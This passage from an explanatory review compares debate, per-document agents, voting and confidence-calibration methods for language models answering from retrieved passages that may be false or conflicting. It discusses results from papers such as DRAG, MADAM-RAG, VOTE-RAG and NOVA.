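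Both first answers were wrong, so choosing between them before the debate would have failed. But the search had found the right passage, and the debate only corrected a misreading of it. The challenger changed its answer after the proponent cited the passage. If the passage had named the wrong person, the same exchange might have led both copies to accept that name.

### Where the debate helped

The table compares DRAG with ordinary retrieval and with an earlier debate method that uses no documents.

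| Question set | One search | Debate without documents | DRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 38.2% | 21.8% | 36.8% |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| PopQA | 37.6% | 21.4% | 38.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 14.8% | 18.2% | 28.8% |
| HotpotQA | 25.8% | 23.0% | 30.8% |
| StrategyQA | 62.6% | 66.2% | 69.2% |

DRAG nearly doubled the score on 2WikiMultihopQA and gained 5 points on HotpotQA, but it lost 1.4 points on Natural Questions. Most of the gain on 2WikiMultihopQA came from the debate about the answer, which reached 26.0% by itself, while the debate about the search reached 16.0%.

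It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from catching bad evidence. Debate without documents also raised the closed-book score on 2WikiMultihopQA from 8.6% to 18.2%, and beat ordinary retrieval. Debating lets the model reason for longer, which would help with multi-hop questions even if every passage were accurate. A fairer baseline would be a single copy of the model that gets the same passages and reasons for as long.

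The questions whose retrieved passages lacked the answer give better evidence. On 176 such questions from TriviaQA, the debate about the answer raised the number of exact matches from 22 (12.5%) to 51 (29.0%). On 139 from Natural Questions, the number rose only from five to seven. The model could answer far more TriviaQA questions from memory, so the challenger had more knowledge to draw on.

The debate about the answer seems to have done harm when the passages did contain the answer. A copy with little relevant information can still lead the other to drop a good answer. On all 500 TriviaQA questions, DRAG got 18 more right than the version with only the search debate. If the 29 extra right answers were also measured against that version, the debate about the answer must have lost a net 11 on the other questions. The same calculation for Natural Questions gives two gained and nine lost.

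Showing the passages to both sides lowered the score on all six datasets. The score fell from 28.8% to 22.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 60.8% to 57.4% on TriviaQA. This supports the view that the challenger is useful mainly because a bad passage can't mislead it at the start.

Adding rounds of debate about the answer did not generally improve accuracy. On TriviaQA, exact match was 62.4% after one round, 60.2% after two and 60.8% after three. On HotpotQA, it fell from 33.4% after one round to 30.8% after three. Hu and colleagues call this "problem drift", meaning that a long argument can wander from the question. Each difference is about a dozen questions, so chance may explain part of it, but one round beat three on four of the five datasets they tested. The full method also made an average of 10.36 model calls per StrategyQA question, seven of them for the debate about the answer, where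 one round would need only three.

### One agent for each document

In DRAG, one copy of the model reads all the passages, so a false passage can still dominate its answer. MADAM-RAG, a method from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gives each document to a separate copy, which answers from it. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary, which the others can use to revise their answers. The process stops when no answer changes, or after three rounds.

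This arrangement can keep several correct answers to an ambiguous question. If the question is when Michael Jordan was born, one document may give 1963 for the basketball player and another 1956 for the professor. The aggregator should keep both years but reject a document that wrongly gives 1998.

The researchers built a test called RAMDocs around such cases. It has 500 questions. Each question has an average of 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents, 1.7 of which are false or unhelpful. A reply counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. They also used FaithEval, where the documents conflict but only one answer is right. The table gives accuracy on both tests.

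| Model and test | No documents | All documents in one prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B, FaithEval | 26.7% | 27.3% | 37.1% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, FaithEval | 31.0% | 21.0% | 34.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, RAMDocs | 5.8% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, RAMDocs | 2.5% | 25.0% | 13.0% | 28.0% |

On FaithEval, conflicting documents lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 10 points, and both remedies recovered more than that. MADAM-RAG's advantage over a single prompt was much smaller on RAMDocs. Astute RAG did badly on RAMDocs with GPT-4o-mini, probably because it looks for the single most reliable answer and drops other valid ones.

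Much of MADAM-RAG's benefit came before any debate. With Llama on FaithEval, it scored 37.8% after reading the documents separately and aggregating the answers once, 10.5 points above the single prompt. The debate rounds that followed added 5.3 points.

False documents still reduced accuracy sharply when they outnumbered true ones. In a test with two valid answers, each supported by one document, the researchers added one to three documents supporting the same false answer. Accuracy with a single prompt and with Astute RAG fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG also got worse but remained the best of the three. An aggregator can reject 1998 for the basketball player because his birth year is well known. For an obscure person, it would have little evidence to use besides the number of documents supporting each answer.

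### Voting

Voting is simpler than debate because the copies never see one another's answers. If three copies each have a probability $p$ of being right, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

This is 78% for $p=0.7$, so voting helps, but 35% for $p=0.4$, so voting hurts. With more possible answers, the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered.

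When copies of a model vote after reading the same passages, their errors aren't independent. Suppose the search returns misleading passages for 30% of questions. Each copy is right 20% of the time on those questions and 90% of the time on the rest, or 69% overall. If the errors were independent, a vote among three copies would raise accuracy to 77%, but with shared passages it reaches only 71%. On the misleading 30%, voting lowers accuracy from 20% to about 10%. With very many copies, overall accuracy would settle at 70%, and false answers would win by large majorities on the misleading questions.

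In *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting*, Xie and Sun (2026) have three copies of a model each write a search query, then pool the results. Three copies then each answer from the whole pool, and the most common answer wins. Using different queries can make the search less dependent on one bad wording, but the final votes all rest on the same text.

The method, VOTE-RAG, scored about the same as DRAG on five of the six sets, including 28.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA. On StrategyQA it scored 61.6%, well below DRAG's 69.2%. It also scored a point lower than a single search on StrategyQA and Natural Questions. Still, three copies of the model need only six calls, and the copies within each stage can run at the same time.

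Xie and Sun's score of 61.1% on TriviaQA can't come from a single run, because they tested 500 questions per set and a single run can only give multiples of 0.2%. The scores may be averages of several runs, though the paper doesn't describe any. The results for the other methods exactly match those of Hu and colleagues, so they probably come from the earlier paper. Xie and Sun also write that DRAG gets worse with seven copies but give no scores. Their own method improved from 61.1% with three copies to 63.2% with seven on TriviaQA, and from 29.8% to 30.7% on HotpotQA.

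In other experiments, the effect of voting depended on the model. The Astute RAG experiments included a method that samples several replies from one model and has it choose the most consistent. Voting this way raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average from 55.5% to 58.7% and Mistral-Large's from 54.7% to 59.5%. The smaller Mistral-Nemo fell from 48.3% to 39.6%, slightly below its closed-book score. The method used about three times as many tokens as the other methods.

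Giving each voter a different passage makes their errors more independent, but most passages don't contain the answer. In the SuRe experiments, two methods that answered from each passage separately and then combined the answers scored 23.6% and 24.1%, below the 26.6% for ordinary retrieval. A voter that sees only one passage also can't answer questions that require combining facts from two.

### Lower confidence instead of a better answer

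If a model can't tell which passage is true, it can at least express less confidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured how well models do this by asking them to state their confidence with each answer. Their main measure, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into ten groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\left|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\right|$$

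Here $B_m$ is one of the groups and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a model is 90% confident in every answer but only half are correct, the error is 0.40. With ordinary search results, the four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had average errors between 0.41 and 0.58.

The researchers then gave two of the models a gold passage with and without two bad ones. Adding false passages barely changed the models' stated confidence but made it a much poorer guide to accuracy. Adding irrelevant passages raised their confidence, so a model can sound more certain merely because it has read more text.

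NOVA trains a model to ignore irrelevant passages and to fall back on its own knowledge if the passages conflict or none of them helps. For the training data, a Gemini model wrote false and unhelpful passages for HotpotQA questions. The model in training then produced several replies to each question, judging every passage before answering. The researchers kept about 2,000 replies that judged the passages correctly, followed these rules, and gave high confidence to right answers or low confidence to wrong ones.

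Training lowered the average error from 0.411 to 0.266 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.366 to 0.264 for Qwen2.5-7B. Putting the rules in the prompt without training lowered it to 0.314 and 0.323. Sampling three answers and averaging the confidence of the most common one lowered it only to 0.352 and 0.360, as one would expect if a bad passage misleads all three samples in the same way.

When passages conflict, the rule requires the model to answer as if it had read nothing, even if one of them is right. For a recent event, that would replace useful evidence with a guess. The guess should at least come with low confidence, so a system that can decline to answer could withhold it. Average accuracy stayed the same or improved for three of the four models, so the training didn't improve calibration simply by giving up correct answers. The researchers tested no larger models.

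### When the judge has the same blind spots

In nearly all of these methods, the judge is a copy of the model that wrote the answer, so it has the same gaps and misconceptions. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions wrongly and a judge corrects 80% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, 6% of the answers stay wrong, but if it shares the misconceptions behind half of them, 18% do. Repeating the check wouldn't help with the errors that come from shared misconceptions.

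The Astute RAG results give a rough idea of how large the shared part is. Claude's answers with and without retrieval were both right on about 45% of questions and both wrong on about 35%. No judge could fix that 35% by choosing between the two answers, although Astute RAG corrected a few by combining partial information. Kawada and Kellis found that models are most easily persuaded by their own typical mistakes, which also supports the objection. A false passage that repeats a common misconception would probably convince the proponent, the challenger and the judge.

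Despite this objection, a model can sometimes correct itself. The same Claude model chose the right side in about 80% of the conflicts between its memory and the passages, and two copies of Llama worked out whom Fez married. Many errors come from what a copy has read or overlooked rather than from its memory, so another copy with different text in its prompt can catch them. This also explains why DRAG did worse when both sides saw the passages.

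A judge from another developer might share fewer misconceptions, though models trained on much the same web text would still have many in common. No model can tell from memory which of two reports about yesterday's events is false, so in such cases searching for an independent source would be more useful than another round of debate.

The newest models in the experiments on reflection, debate and voting described here date from early 2025, so the size of the gains may not carry over to late-2026 models. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, which may already give them some of the benefit of a debate. But Luo and colleagues, who tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, found that false documents still often displaced answers the models reliably gave without them. A copy of the model that hasn't seen the false document could supply those answers, but the judge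 would still have to choose them over a fluent passage.
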